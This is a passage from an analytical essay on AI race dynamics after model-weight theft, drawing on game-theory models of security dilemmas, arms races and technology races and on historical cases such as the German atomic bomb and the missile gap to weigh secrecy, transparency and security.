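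The game also differs from Levin's race in that a reckless winner harms nobody else and the loser is never at risk. It therefore tests how people behave under competitive pressure, but not whether the prospect of a shared catastrophe would make them more cautious.

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues had seven language models play the same game against copies of themselves. Over the first five rounds, people had made unsafe moves 56% of the time, while the models ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Claude Opus 5 at 33%. Individual people varied widely, but each model mostly kept to a few patterns. Claude Opus 5, for example, almost always played unsafe when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high. This is much closer to how a calculating player would act than the people's behaviour was.

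When the researchers told models to act as a risk-seeking executive, the share of unsafe moves was 50 to 98 percentage points higher than when they told them to act as a risk-averse one. People's measured attitudes to risk had made almost no difference to how they played.

It isn't clear how well the models understood the game, because Pham and colleagues tested this in detail only on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small older model that wasn't among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out the current state of the race only 37% of the time and the expected payoff only 17% of the time. Much stronger models have come out since. An AI adviser's judgment of a real race may depend less on its general caution than on what its government or company tells it to prioritize.

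## How does one side's fear feed the other's?

In a trust dilemma, both sides would rather be careful, but each rushes if it thinks the other probably will. A participant in the discussion where Levin set out the scenario gave an example of how that suspicion can grow. Two projects are equally advanced, but neither can see how far the other has got, and each thinks there is a 30% chance that the other is well ahead. If falling well behind would be very bad, each puts more into its own systems as a precaution. Each then notices the other's increase and responds with another of its own, and so on.

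Suppose, with invented numbers, that projects A and B are level, but each thinks there is a 30% chance that the other is well ahead. A project that is well ahead always speeds up to finish the job, and any other project speeds up half the time, out of fear. When A sees B speed up, it should raise its estimate that B is well ahead from 30% to 46%, which is 0.3 divided by (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5). When B sees A speed up, it should raise its estimate about A by the same amount. Both are now more afraid, though they are still level and neither has reasoned badly.

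### The security dilemma

In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) argues that many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. A householder can put bars on the windows without threatening anyone else, but states rarely have such harmless options. Britain needed a strong navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but that navy could also cut Germany off from its colonies and trade. When Germany built a powerful fleet before the First World War, Britain objected that the fleet could only be an offensive weapon.

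Compute has the same double use. If X moves chips from safety work to research just because it fears being overtaken, Y sees the same faster progress as it would if X wanted to dominate Y.

Jervis thinks the dilemma is driven most strongly by the fear of being exploited, which depends on how much a side suffers if it cooperates and the other doesn't. A state that can survive being cheated can wait to see what the other does. In the American debate about the hydrogen bomb, opponents of a crash programme thought the country had enough margin of safety to survive a Soviet lead, while supporters thought catastrophe was almost certain if the Soviet Union got the bomb first. X's situation is close to the one the opponents described when it can count on 17 months, and much closer to the one the supporters described when it can count on 5.

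Leaders can also overlook the option of mutual restraint. Jervis cites a 1903 British army memo about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The memo favoured building one after comparing what would happen if Britain built, if Russia did, and if both did, but it left out the possibility that neither would.

### Schelling's burglar

In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1958) asks whether such fears can grow even between rational players. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) gives the example of a householder who goes downstairs with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to.

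In Schelling's first model, the two sides' fear of each other's fear either adds nothing to the risk of a mistaken or irrational attack or makes war certain. Peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, being surprised −0.5 and a simultaneous attack 0. Each side has some chance of attacking by mistake or irrationally, and both sides know these chances. If the chances are 20% each, waiting is worth 0.64 and attacking 0.4, so both wait. If they are 80% each, waiting is worth 0.04 and attacking 0.1, so both attack. The switch from waiting to attacking happens at 50%.

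Fear does build up gradually if people shoot from nervousness, or if a group votes and its members have different thresholds. It can also build up through a warning system. A side that thinks an attack has become more likely will want its system to react to weaker evidence, which produces more false alarms and gives the other side more to fear. An intelligence agency watching for a rival's sprint to superintelligence would face the same choice. If it reports sprints on weaker evidence, it will miss fewer real ones, but its own government will start more sprints in response to false alarms.

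### An arms race that almost nobody wants

Schelling's calm players know each other's payoffs, so each can work out how much fear would make the other attack. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) drops the assumption that payoffs are known. Two sides each decide whether to arm. Each side knows its own cost of arming, *c*, but knows only how likely each possible cost is for the other. The table shows one side's payoff, where *m* is the gain from arming alone and *d* is the loss from being unarmed when the other side arms.

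| | The other arms | The other does not arm |
|---|---|---|
| **Arm** | −*c* | *m* − *c* |
| **Do not arm** | −*d* | 0 |

For X and Y, arming means rushing, and *c* is mainly the extra risk of disaster that a side thinks rushing brings. If the other side arms with probability *q*, arming is worth (1 − *q*)*m* − *c* on average and not arming is worth −*qd*. A side therefore arms if *c* is at most *qd* + (1 − *q*)*m*.

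Suppose costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and *m* is 0.05. Then 5% of possible opponents have such low costs that they arm whatever the other side does. The rest know this, so each sees at least a 5% chance of facing an armed opponent. At *d* = 0.9, that chance leads every side with a cost below 0.0925 to arm, which is 9.25% of sides. This raises the chance of facing an armed opponent to 9.25%, so 12.9% arm, and so on. Each round adds 85% as many sides as the one before, and the total settles at one third.

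The final share is *m*/(1 − *d* + *m*), up to a maximum of 100%, and it rises steeply as *d* approaches 1:

| Loss from being caught unarmed (*d*) | Share that arms |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9% |
| 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.9 | 33% |
| 0.95 | 50% |
| 1 or more | 100% |

In the last row, everyone arms as long as *m* is above zero, even if only one side in a thousand really wants to arm.

Baliga and Sjöström assume that even the most reluctant side would rather arm than be caught unarmed, so *d* is higher than every possible cost. If costs are evenly spread, everyone then arms. The rows with *d* below 1 drop this assumption. At *d* = 0.9, a tenth of sides wouldn't arm even if they were certain the other side would, which stops the chain before it reaches everyone.

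The chain can also stop if low costs are rare. Suppose the share of sides with a cost below *c* is *c*², so that only 1% have a cost below 0.1. With *d* = 1.1 and *m* = 0.05, only 0.3% arm in one equilibrium, but everyone arms in another. Fear spreads through sides that are almost reckless, so X should ask how likely Y is to be almost reckless as well as truly reckless. The fear also has to be mutual. Baliga and Sjöström show that the chain can't start if everyone knows one side's preferences.

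### What talk can change

The two sides might talk before they choose. Economists call talk "cheap" if it binds nobody and doesn't directly affect either side's payoff. Baliga and Sjöström find an equilibrium in which cheap talk works, even though promises of peace may be hard to believe when each side wants the other to stay unarmed.

Sides with very low arming costs send a peaceful message to deceive, and sides with high costs send it sincerely. Sides in between send a hostile message. If both messages are hostile, neither side arms, because each has learned that the other would arm only in response. If one is hostile and one peaceful, both sides arm. If both are peaceful, only the deceivers arm.

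The sides in between accept more arms races in return for knowing what the other side will do. Because they send a different message, they also leave the group that sends the peaceful one. The fear would have spread through them, so their leaving breaks the chain.

With evenly spread costs, *d* = 1.2 and *m* = 0.05, both sides are certain to arm if they can't talk. If they can talk, Baliga and Sjöström's equations allow an equilibrium with a 43% chance that neither arms, a 30% chance that both do, and a 27% chance that only one does, against an opponent who trusted it. At *m* = 0.01, the chance that neither arms is 63%, and it approaches 100% as *m* approaches zero.

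So talk helps most when very few sides want to arm for its own sake, and even then some sincere sides get cheated. Baliga and Sjöström give the example of Hitler, who signed a naval agreement with Britain in 1935 without intending to keep it. In a prisoner's dilemma, talk is useless because each side would arm whatever the other said.

### Do X and Y frighten each other?

In this model, a rival's rushing makes a side more eager to rush only if *d* is larger than *m*. The odds of winning give a rough measure of both. If each side's second step takes as long as its first, Y has a 9% chance of winning when both sides run at half speed or both run at full speed. Its chance rises to 22% if only X slows to half speed and falls to 3% if only Y does.

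X therefore loses 13 percentage points by being careful alone and gains 6 by rushing alone, so the more it suspects that Y is rushing, the more reason it has to rush too. The figures are reversed for Y, which gains 13 points by rushing alone and loses only 6 by being careful alone. On these numbers, Y rushes mainly because it sees an opportunity, and it has less reason to rush if it expects X to do so.

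Between two equal projects, the gain and the loss are the same size, so the odds of winning don't produce a spiral by themselves, but two other things can. First, if both sides are careful, they may have time to agree on terms under which neither loses, and a side that rushes alone loses that chance. Second, being careful prevents less harm if the rival is already endangering everyone, as in the model by Abraham and colleagues. Either could bring Y into the spiral too. For example, Y would have more to fear than to gain if it valued the prospect of an agreement more than a 7-point higher chance of winning.

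### The German bomb

German scientists split the uranium atom in 1938, and many physicists believed that Germany might be as much as two years ahead in building a nuclear weapon, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation. Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt in August 1939. In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who ran the Manhattan Project's laboratory in Chicago, wrote that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they should be dropping atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the American bombs were due. Compton had no intelligence on the German programme, so he assumed that the Germans were just as capable and had started earlier.

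That same month, Germany decided against a full-scale effort. It would have taken too long and needed too much labour and material, and German officials thought it very unlikely that anyone else would succeed. But the fear had some basis. Walker argues in *Heisenberg, Goudsmit and the German Atomic Bomb* that the German research really was a nuclear weapons programme and that its scientists knew what they were doing. The programme never grew to an industrial scale, however.

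By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that the German programme was making no progress toward a bomb. General Leslie Groves, who led the Manhattan Project, replied in January 1944 that he couldn't treat this as final while any real doubt remained. That answer is rational if *d* is large enough. If facing a German bomb without having one was 20 times as bad as the cost of the project, fear alone justified the work until the chance of a German bomb fell below 5%.

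The proof that Germany had no atomic weapons came from Alsos, an Allied mission that followed the advancing troops to seize German documents, materials and scientists. In November 1944 the mission found papers in Strasbourg that its scientific leader, Samuel Goudsmit, described as irrefutable evidence, according to the U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*. The first American atomic test came eight months later.

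The work did not slow down. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, left Los Alamos because he no longer had a reason to be there, and he was the only scientist who left on those grounds. By then the project had other purposes, including using the bomb against Japan. In 1954 Einstein told an old friend that signing the letter to Roosevelt had been the "one great mistake" of his life, according to The Jerusalem Post's *This Week in History*.

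Einstein's letter may still have been reasonable in 1939, despite his regret, because nobody could then rule out a German bomb. Carrying on at full speed in late 1944 is harder to justify by fear of Germany. The case also shows only half of the spiral, since fear made the United States sprint, but the American sprint didn't frighten Germany into one of its own. The Soviet Union responded instead, with the help of its spies.

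### The missile gap

After the Soviet Union tested a long-range missile and launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, American officials came to believe in a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favor. The Air Force and the CIA expected the Soviet Union to have several hundred long-range missiles by 1960 or 1961, which might have been enough to destroy most American bombers on the ground. The United States hurried to build its own missiles. Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at RAND, later wrote that a secret estimate in 1961 put the Soviet total at four missiles, when the United States had about forty.

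The Soviet Union had decided in 1958 not to build up quickly, but its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that it was turning out missiles "like sausages", so the Americans had some reason for their fear. The Soviet Union began its own large build-up some years after the American one, probably partly because of the American missiles. If so, the missile gap is a better example of the full spiral than the German bomb.

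Real restraint doesn't always reassure a rival. The United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969, but Soviet leaders assumed it was cheating and built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

These cases are well known because the fears turned out to be wrong, so we can't use them to estimate how often leaders overestimate a rival. Leaders also underestimate rivals. American officials expected the Soviet Union to take about a decade to build an atomic bomb, but it took four years.

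### How a stolen AI differs from a warhead

Owning a warhead does little to speed up building the next one, and a country with several thousand gains almost nothing from more, so it can stop without falling further behind. A near-automated AI researcher helps to build its own successor, so a side that stops while its rival continues may fall behind permanently. This raises *d*, and the table above shows how strongly the outcome can depend on *d*.

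Theft also gives X better grounds for fear than Compton had, because X knows that Y has the same model, while Compton could only guess that the Germans knew what the Americans knew. But X also knows roughly how much compute a step takes, so it could be reassured if it were confident that Y had only a fifth as many chips. The Manhattan Project's leaders could take similar comfort as the project grew and they saw how hard it would be for Germany to match.

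Above all, X and Y lack time to find out that they are wrong. The Americans took more than two years, from mid-1942 to late 1944, to establish that Germany wasn't close to a bomb, and the mistaken belief in a missile gap lasted almost four. On Levin's central figures, X could reach superintelligence in 8 months.

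## Does knowing more about the rival calm the race?

Belief in the missile gap ended when the United States got a better count of Soviet missiles, so X and Y might also calm down if they knew more about each other's progress. But a project that gets its first accurate information about a rival may learn that the rival is close behind. Researchers have compared these possibilities in two models of dangerous technology races.

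### A race that the better team always wins

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes the simpler model. Each team has a capability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1, which is also the chance that its AI works without causing a disaster. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − η if a rival's AI succeeds, where η is the enmity between them. At η = 0.9, a rival's success is worth 0.1, as in the break-even calculation.

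The equilibrium depends on what the teams know. With no information, they don't know even their own capability. For example, a developer may know exactly how many chips it has but not how hard the next AI is to build. Two such teams choose the same safety level, *s*. If one of them lowers its level by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth η*s*. But its AI is more dangerous by ε in the half of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance at *s* = μ/(2η). If that figure is above 1, both teams choose full safety.

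With private information, each team knows only its own capability, *x*, and chooses a safety level of *x*/(1 + η), up to a maximum of 1. A strong team can be careful because it will probably win anyway. The danger comes from races in which both teams are weak.

With public information, only the gap between the teams matters. If the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety level *s*, the laggard must choose a safety level below *s* − Δ to win. Winning is worth at most *s* − Δ to the laggard, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − η)*s*. The leader can therefore raise *s* to Δ/η before the laggard is tempted to undercut it. At η = 0.9 and a gap of 0.3, the leader's safety level is one third, so a disaster is twice as likely as a success. With the same η, the leader can be completely safe once the gap reaches 0.9.

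For two teams with an enmity of 0.9, the formulas give these average disaster risks:

| Range of capability (μ) | No information | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 72% | 82% | 81% |
| 1 | 44% | 65% | 63% |
| 2 | 0% | 30% | 38% |
| 4 | 0% | 8% | 21% |

Ignorance is safest in every row. Whether hiding capabilities from the rival also helps depends on μ, which measures how much capability matters compared with cutting safety. When μ is large, public information is more dangerous than private information because the two teams are rarely both weak but are still fairly often close together. When μ is small, private information can be more dangerous. With μ and η both at 0.5, for example, the risk is 78% with private information and 67% with public.

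More competitors usually increase the risk. At μ = 2, a third team raises the three risks to 26%, 46% and 50%. This matters here because stolen weights can reach more than one rival.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest more sharing when capability matters little and enmity is low, and more secrecy when capability matters a lot or enmity is high. They also warn that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust an agreement needs.

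### A race with luck

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep most of their model but add luck. State *i* has performance *k*ᵢ = *x*ᵢ − *s*ᵢ, its capability minus its safety level, and its chance of beating state *j* is

P(*i* wins) = e^(*m k*ᵢ) / (e^(*m k*ᵢ) + e^(*m k*ⱼ))

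where e is about 2.718. The number *m* is the decisiveness of the race. At *m* = 0 the race is a coin toss. A performance lead of 0.5 wins 73% of the time at *m* = 2, 92% at *m* = 5 and almost always at *m* = 20. Armstrong and colleagues' model is the limit as *m* becomes infinite.

Suppose two states know they are equally capable, with *m* = 5 and η = 0.9. If both are completely safe, each wins half the time and expects a payoff of 0.55. But if one state cuts its safety by a percentage point, its chance of winning rises by *m*/4, or 1.25 points. Both keep cutting until *s* = 2/(*m*η), which is 0.44. Each still wins half the time, but the risk of disaster is now 56% and the expected payoff has fallen to 0.24.

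Solving the model's equations for other gaps, again with public information and an enmity of 0.9, gives these disaster risks:

| Capability gap | *m* = 2 | *m* = 5 | *m* = 10 | *m* = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 56% | 78% | 89% |
| 0.25 | 2% | 52% | 71% | 77% |
| 0.5 | 5% | 41% | 53% | 54% |
| 1 | 5% | 10% | 9% | 4% |

News about the rival can therefore make the race safer or more dangerous. In a decisive race, two states that learn they are far apart end up much safer than two that learn they are close. At *m* = 2, the gap hardly matters, because cutting safety gains a state too little.

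At this level of enmity, the leader becomes more cautious as its lead grows. At *m* = 5, its safety level rises from 0.44 to 1 as the gap grows from 0 to 1, while the laggard's falls from 0.44 to 0.34. The laggard keeps taking risks even though it knows it is far behind, but it wins only 16% of the time. Its low chance of winning is less reassuring if a loser's AI can also cause a disaster, as Emery-Xu and colleagues allow in an extension. If the loser's safety counts as much as the winner's, the risk of disaster between equals at *m* = 5 rises from 56% to 76%, partly because each side gets less of the benefit of its own caution.

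Comparing public with private information requires averaging over all the capability gaps that might be revealed. Emery-Xu and colleagues do this with μ = 1.44 and η = 0.9, and find that public information is riskier only when *m* is above 6. As *m* falls, close rivals who know each other's capability become more careful quickly, because a small cut in safety no longer wins the race. States that know only their own capability adjust more slowly.

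The disadvantage of public information may be small even above 6. At those values, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas, which leave out luck, give a risk of 49% with either kind of information. But if capabilities ranged more widely, public information would still be clearly worse.

### What history adds

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with four historical cases. In one, they suggest that Khrushchev boasted about Soviet missiles hoping the United States would give up the race, and that proof of how many missiles the Soviets had might have prevented much of the American build-up.

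In the space race, public information showed that a rival was close. President Eisenhower gave the American satellite programme little urgency until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, and the United States launched its own satellite four months later. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, by contrast, everyone can see how far ahead the nuclear powers are, and countries such as Argentina and Brazil decided not to race even though they had the technical ability to build a bomb.

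The South African case is meant to show that secrecy can prevent a race between close rivals. South Africa secretly assembled its first nuclear weapon in 1979 and had six by 1990, without causing others to build more. This is a weak example of close rivals because the two superpowers were far ahead. The treaty case is also mixed, since members get help with peaceful nuclear technology and a country that tried to build a bomb would risk retaliation. The missile and satellite cases fit better, but they show more clearly that news can speed up a race than that it makes anyone neglect safety.

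### How decisive is a race to superintelligence?

Decisiveness here means how reliably the better performer wins. The model covers the size of the winner's gain separately, under enmity, so a race for total power could still be decided by chance.

Emery-Xu and colleagues think a race becomes more decisive as it nears the end, because the sides learn what works. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons. By 1942, the United States could forecast fairly accurately how long its bombs would take to build. The physicist Edward Teller had feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Calculations showed this to be improbable, and the United States later went ahead with the first test although some worry remained.

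In Levin's scenario, X and Y are near the end of the race, but neither knows how long a step takes. The earlier results for this scenario allow a rough estimate of the model's *m*, which is how much the natural logarithm of a side's odds of winning falls for each unit of safety it adds. If each side's second step takes as long as its first, slowing to half speed cuts X's odds from about 10 to 1 to about 3.5 to 1, so the logarithm falls by 1.05. If slowing down removes the whole 20% disaster risk, safety rises by 0.2 and *m* is about 5. If it only halves the risk, *m* is about 10. If the lengths of a side's two steps are independent, X's odds fall from 49 to 1 to about 8 to 1, which gives an *m* of 9 or 18 in the same two cases.

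Most of these values are above 6, so openness could well make this race more dangerous on average. But 6 is the threshold for one choice of μ and η, and *m* also depends on how much safety a slowdown adds. If the disaster risk were 50% at full speed and 25% at half speed, *m* would be only 4 to 7. The race is more decisive if both sides face the same difficulty, because luck then matters less. If X's doubt about its own steps applies equally to Y's, the lowest estimate rises from 5 to about 7.

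### What the theft reveals

When Y steals X's weights, it learns exactly how good X's model was on that day. In Levin's scenario, X knows about the theft, so it learns that Y has a model at least that good. Both sides now know more about each other, but the theft has also narrowed the gap between their models.

The same conversion gives a rough idea of how much closer the theft brings X and Y. If the steps are independent and half speed removes all the disaster risk, X's lead on the model's scale is more than 0.75 without the theft and about 0.43 with it. At *m* = 10, narrowing the gap from 0.75 to 0.43 raises the model's disaster risk from 32% to 59%. Those levels are too high for the scenario, because a side in the model can cut safety until disaster is certain, while X at full speed runs a risk of only 20%. But narrowing the gap probably raises the risk in the scenario too, so the theft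 pushes X and Y towards the dangerous case in which rivals know they are close.

Ordinary spying could have a better effect. If Y's agents reported on X's progress without bringing back the model, Y would learn about X without getting any closer. (Letting a rival use a model without copying it, as a form of verification, would fall somewhere in between.)

X's knowledge of Y probably does more to calm the race than Y's knowledge of X. In the model, a laggard at high enmity gambles even when it knows it is far behind, so learning how strong X is won't necessarily make Y careful. But a reliable count of Y's chips, which the theft doesn't provide, could reassure X.

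A theft also leaves one side able to see the other but not the reverse, and neither model covers such a race. *Information disclosure in preemption races* (Bobtcheff, Lévy and Mariotti, 2025) studies a similar problem among firms that have separate evidence about the same risky project and compete to invest first. It finds that rules promoting disclosure by everyone may backfire when competition is severe, and that when disclosure is unequal, the overall result is best if the firms are as unequal as possible. But these firms learn whether a project is worth having, not how strong a rival is, so the findings are only suggestive for X and Y.

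Closeness isn't dangerous in every model; in Stafford and colleagues' model, a bitter rival that catches up can put more effort into safety. This doesn't happen in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model when information is public, because only the gap matters and a gain for both sides changes nothing. The theft would make Y safer in this way only if Y also learned how to make the next model safe, and it may learn little about that from the weights alone.

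The experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han also can't show whether knowing more about the rival calms the race. Every player saw the opponent's last move, progress, payoff and accumulated risk, so there was no comparison group that lacked this information.

### What a single choice leaves out

In both models, each side chooses its safety level once, without seeing the other's choice. X and Y could change course every week for months. If each can watch the other, it can slow down on the condition that the other does too. Neither model can capture this benefit of openness, as Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes Fudenberg and Koh's model of a race over time, in which hidden capabilities make it harder to sustain pacing, or keeping to a speed that safety work can match. In such a race, it also matters how quickly each side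 notices a change, and *Racing to Ruin* (2026) treats transparency in terms of this detection lag.

Capability is also fixed in both models, whereas X and Y are racing to improve theirs. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, by Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, shows that even a tiny head start can make rivals give up, depending on whether a firm that is behind can leapfrog the leader. A stolen AI researcher gives Y some hope of leapfrogging, so Y may not give up when it sees X's lead.

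In *Designing Dynamic Contests*, Bimpikis, Ehsani and Mostagir study how the organiser of a contest should reveal the standings. News of a competitor's progress shows that the project is feasible, but it can also make those who are behind put in less effort. That loss of effort is usually a drawback in ordinary innovation, but it would be welcome in a race that could end in disaster.

A side's knowledge of its rival also goes out of date. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models AI firms whose internal capabilities become visible only after a deployment lag. If that lag were 4 months, X could finish a step before Y saw any sign of it.

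Finally, both models take the information as given, but real rivals decide what to reveal and may bluff, as Khrushchev did. They may also disagree about how decisive the race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that a state that doesn't think the race is decisive might still cut safety because it believes its rival does. Knowing exactly how many chips the rival has wouldn't remove that fear.

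## Does better protection against theft slow the race or speed it up?

If Y steals X's model, Y learns how good the model is but also gets the model itself. Levin wrote the scenario during an argument about this trade-off on the forum LessWrong. A participant had said it was very important that nobody steal a model capable of starting a dash to superintelligence, and Oliver Habryka, who helps run the site, asked whether it was.

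### A protected lead or a hidden rival

Levin's answer rests on the extra 12 months that X can count on if Y has to build its own model. X can use that time for safety work and for talks with Y. Covino and Delaney, in *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, likewise see security as the way to keep the American lead over China, which the experts they cite put at only 7 to 10 months. Even a lead that short would be worth protecting in Levin's scenario. Y would need at least 7 months to catch up and then, if it was lucky, 10 more for the two steps. In those 17 months X could reach superintelligence with 47% of its chips. If Y had the weights, it would need only the 10 months, and X would have to use 80% of its chips to reach superintelligence in that time.

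Habryka was more worried that a country that can't steal its rival's model can't check how good it is, and might race against capabilities that don't exist. Habryka guessed that the best equilibrium would let major nations access each other's models. Habryka also expected compute to matter more than weights, since doing something dangerous with a stolen model would take hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of chips, which are hard to hide. But Habryka wasn't confident, and said it was unclear whether protecting models makes racing better or worse.

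Others replied that a thief can use the weights as well as inspect them. Habryka conceded that it would be very scary if more of the world's chips could run the best AI researcher.

Strong security could also leave the leader unsure whether it is ahead. A reader of *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, a study of the Soviet atomic spies, asked how a leader would know it was leading if nobody could spy. A cautious leader would assume that its rival is at least as far along. But this would cancel the benefit of security only if X were very suspicious. Suppose X's weights haven't been stolen, but X sees a 20% chance that Y secretly has a similar model. If X runs at half speed, its risk of being overtaken is then about 3%, compared with 11% if it knows that Y has the weights.

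### A bigger prize for the winner

Two posts on the Effective Altruism Forum raise a different objection, that strong security makes winning more valuable and losing worse because the winner can keep its AI to itself for longer. Jordan, in *Securing AI Labs could actually make things worse*, compares two extremes. If anyone could steal any model, nobody would gain an advantage by training one, so only a philanthropist would pay for it. If theft were impossible, the first to build AGI could dominate everyone else, so the incentive to race would be huge.

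Suppose the loser has a chance *t* of copying the winner's superintelligence soon afterwards. Suppose also that each side values its own safe victory at 1, a rival's safe victory at 0.1, and sharing superintelligence at 0.55, halfway between the two. Winning is then worth 0.9 × (1 − *t*) more than losing, so a 50% chance of theft halves the difference.

X's gain from rushing is roughly this difference times the rise in its chance of winning. If Y can't steal anything, running at full speed instead of half speed raises X's chance by only about one percentage point, for a gain of 0.009. If Y has the current model and a 50% chance of copying the superintelligence, the difference is half as large, but full speed raises X's chance by 9 points, for a gain of about 0.04. Strong security therefore doubles the difference but leaves X with less than a quarter of the gain from rushing. X would gain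 less from rushing under weak security only if *t* were above about 89%.

When two projects are equal, neither has a lead to protect, and better security instead gives each more reason to accelerate. In the earlier example from Abraham and colleagues, accelerating raised a country's chance of winning from 50% to 80%. That increase is worth 0.27 if the winner can keep its superintelligence to itself, but only 0.135 if the loser has a 50% chance of copying it.

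Jordan points out that if the argument were right, nobody would put much money into AGI while governments can steal it, yet OpenAI had just raised $40 billion. One likely reason investors weren't put off is that a thief gets neither the victim's customers nor its chips, and would find it hard to sell a stolen model openly. If weak security hasn't deterred investors, strong security probably won't attract many more. The argument may apply better to states, because a state that wants military power can use a stolen model without selling it.

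### Access without a copy

A participant in the LessWrong discussion suggested a compromise in which X would keep the weights on its own machines but let Y send requests to the model. Habryka thought this could provide much of the benefit, if Y could be sure that it was using X's best model and that X hadn't deliberately weakened it.

In the example of two equal projects, each thinks there is a 30% chance that the other is well ahead. Suppose A lets B use a model, which turns out to be about as good as B's own. How much this reassures B depends on how likely A would be to succeed in hiding its best model if it were well ahead. If A would always succeed, B's estimate stays at 30%. If A would succeed half the time, the estimate falls to 18%, and if only one time in five, to 8%.

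Access can also leak what the security was meant to protect. A test of 10,000 requests would use less than a thousandth of the number MiniMax allegedly used to distil Claude, so limiting requests could prevent distillation on that scale. But if X trained the model on its own research methods, a few good questions might extract some of them. Another participant made the same point about biological weapons, since someone who has extracted a recipe no longer needs the model.

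The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* would protect the weights and publish almost everything else, including the code and experimental results. If competitors could see every new algorithm immediately, nobody would gain much by racing to find one. The weights would stay in data centres that could send out only about a megabyte per second, so a terabyte would take almost 12 days to send. There would also be a public copy of everything sent.

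By the plan's very rough estimate, two thirds of algorithmic progress would leak to secret projects under this design, and 14% would leak even if researchers lived on site and could send nothing out. The plan still favors openness, on the grounds that bad regulation is a greater danger than secret projects. It also expects opposition from the leading companies and much of the US executive branch. The plan depends on a deal between the United States and China to limit new algorithms, and X and Y have no such deal.

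A leader can also share some of its technology to persuade a follower to stop racing. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary draft, model a deal in which the follower stops its own research and the leader passes on one older discovery for each new one it makes. The leader will reach the transformative technology first, but the follower gets useful technology for free. If either side cheats, the race resumes. A leader that paid its rival to stay out would stop paying once the rival had fallen too far behind to be a threat. Sharing keeps the gap constant, so the follower remains a threat and the leader has a reason to keep sharing.

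When the stakes are high and even minor discoveries are valuable, this deal works only if the gap between leader and follower is neither too small nor too large. In one example, both sides accept it when the follower is two discoveries behind. The follower would rather race when it is only one behind, and the leader would rather race when the gap is three or more.

This complicates Levin's case for security. A protected lead gives X more time to negotiate but may also give X less reason to. Levin relies on public pressure to get X to negotiate, which works only if the public knows what X is doing.

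### When security comes too late

One participant argued that the important question is when a developer will have extreme security, and described a scenario in which it comes too late. A company with weak security builds a model that speeds up AI research about tenfold, and China steals it immediately. The US government secures the company shortly afterwards, which protects later models from theft. But China can now use the stolen model for AI research, so the United States races to build AI much smarter than humans to stay ahead.

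The earlier calculations show how much X loses from the delay. The middle columns give Y's chance of winning, according to X's beliefs, when Y goes at full speed. The last column shows how far going at half speed must reduce a 20% disaster risk to be worthwhile, if X values a safe victory by Y at 0.1.

| Strong security arrives | X at full speed | X at half speed | Disaster risk must fall to |
|---|---|---|---|
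| Before any theft | under 0.1% | 1% | 19% |
| After Y steals the current model | 2% | 11% | 13% |
| After Y also steals the next model | 9% | 22% | 8% |

X might have to pause its research to install the security, which would slow the race for a while. The participant doubted this would happen, and thought a pause would be more useful later, once a developer has a transformative AI. Pausing would also shrink X's lead. If X stopped for 6 months after the first theft while Y carried on, Y's chance of winning would rise from 2% to about 7%. That is only slightly better for X than carrying on and letting Y steal the next model too.

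Habryka doubted that a developer could keep states out, especially while thousands of employees need access to the model. If that is right, spending on security may well lead to the late lockdown.

X could also misread Y's reason for the theft. In testimony to a US congressional commission, Lohn (2026) said that China appears to be competing in a different race from American companies, which want AGI regardless of cost. China may steal AI technology to strengthen its own industry and weaken American companies' hold on markets. If X responded to such a theft by sprinting, it could start a race that Y had not been running.

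### If spying fails

Katzke and Futerman argue that if X's security works, it creates its own danger. America's rivals may keep pace with its superintelligence project through espionage, but if they can't, they may use force to stop it. Extreme security could even make an attack easier, because it tends to concentrate the project in a few places. A rival might hold back if it thought it could still win, but that requires a race so close that it leaves no time for safety.

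The choice is less stark with Levin's figures. When both sides go at full speed, the theft raises Y's own estimate of its chance of winning from 2% to 6%. A rival that would attack at 2% would probably consider attacking at 6% too. The theft would do more to prevent an attack if Y had more compute.

Even if Y's spies can't copy terabytes of weights, they might still be able to report how many chips X is using and how its research is going. One LessWrong participant thought spies might provide enough verification by default.

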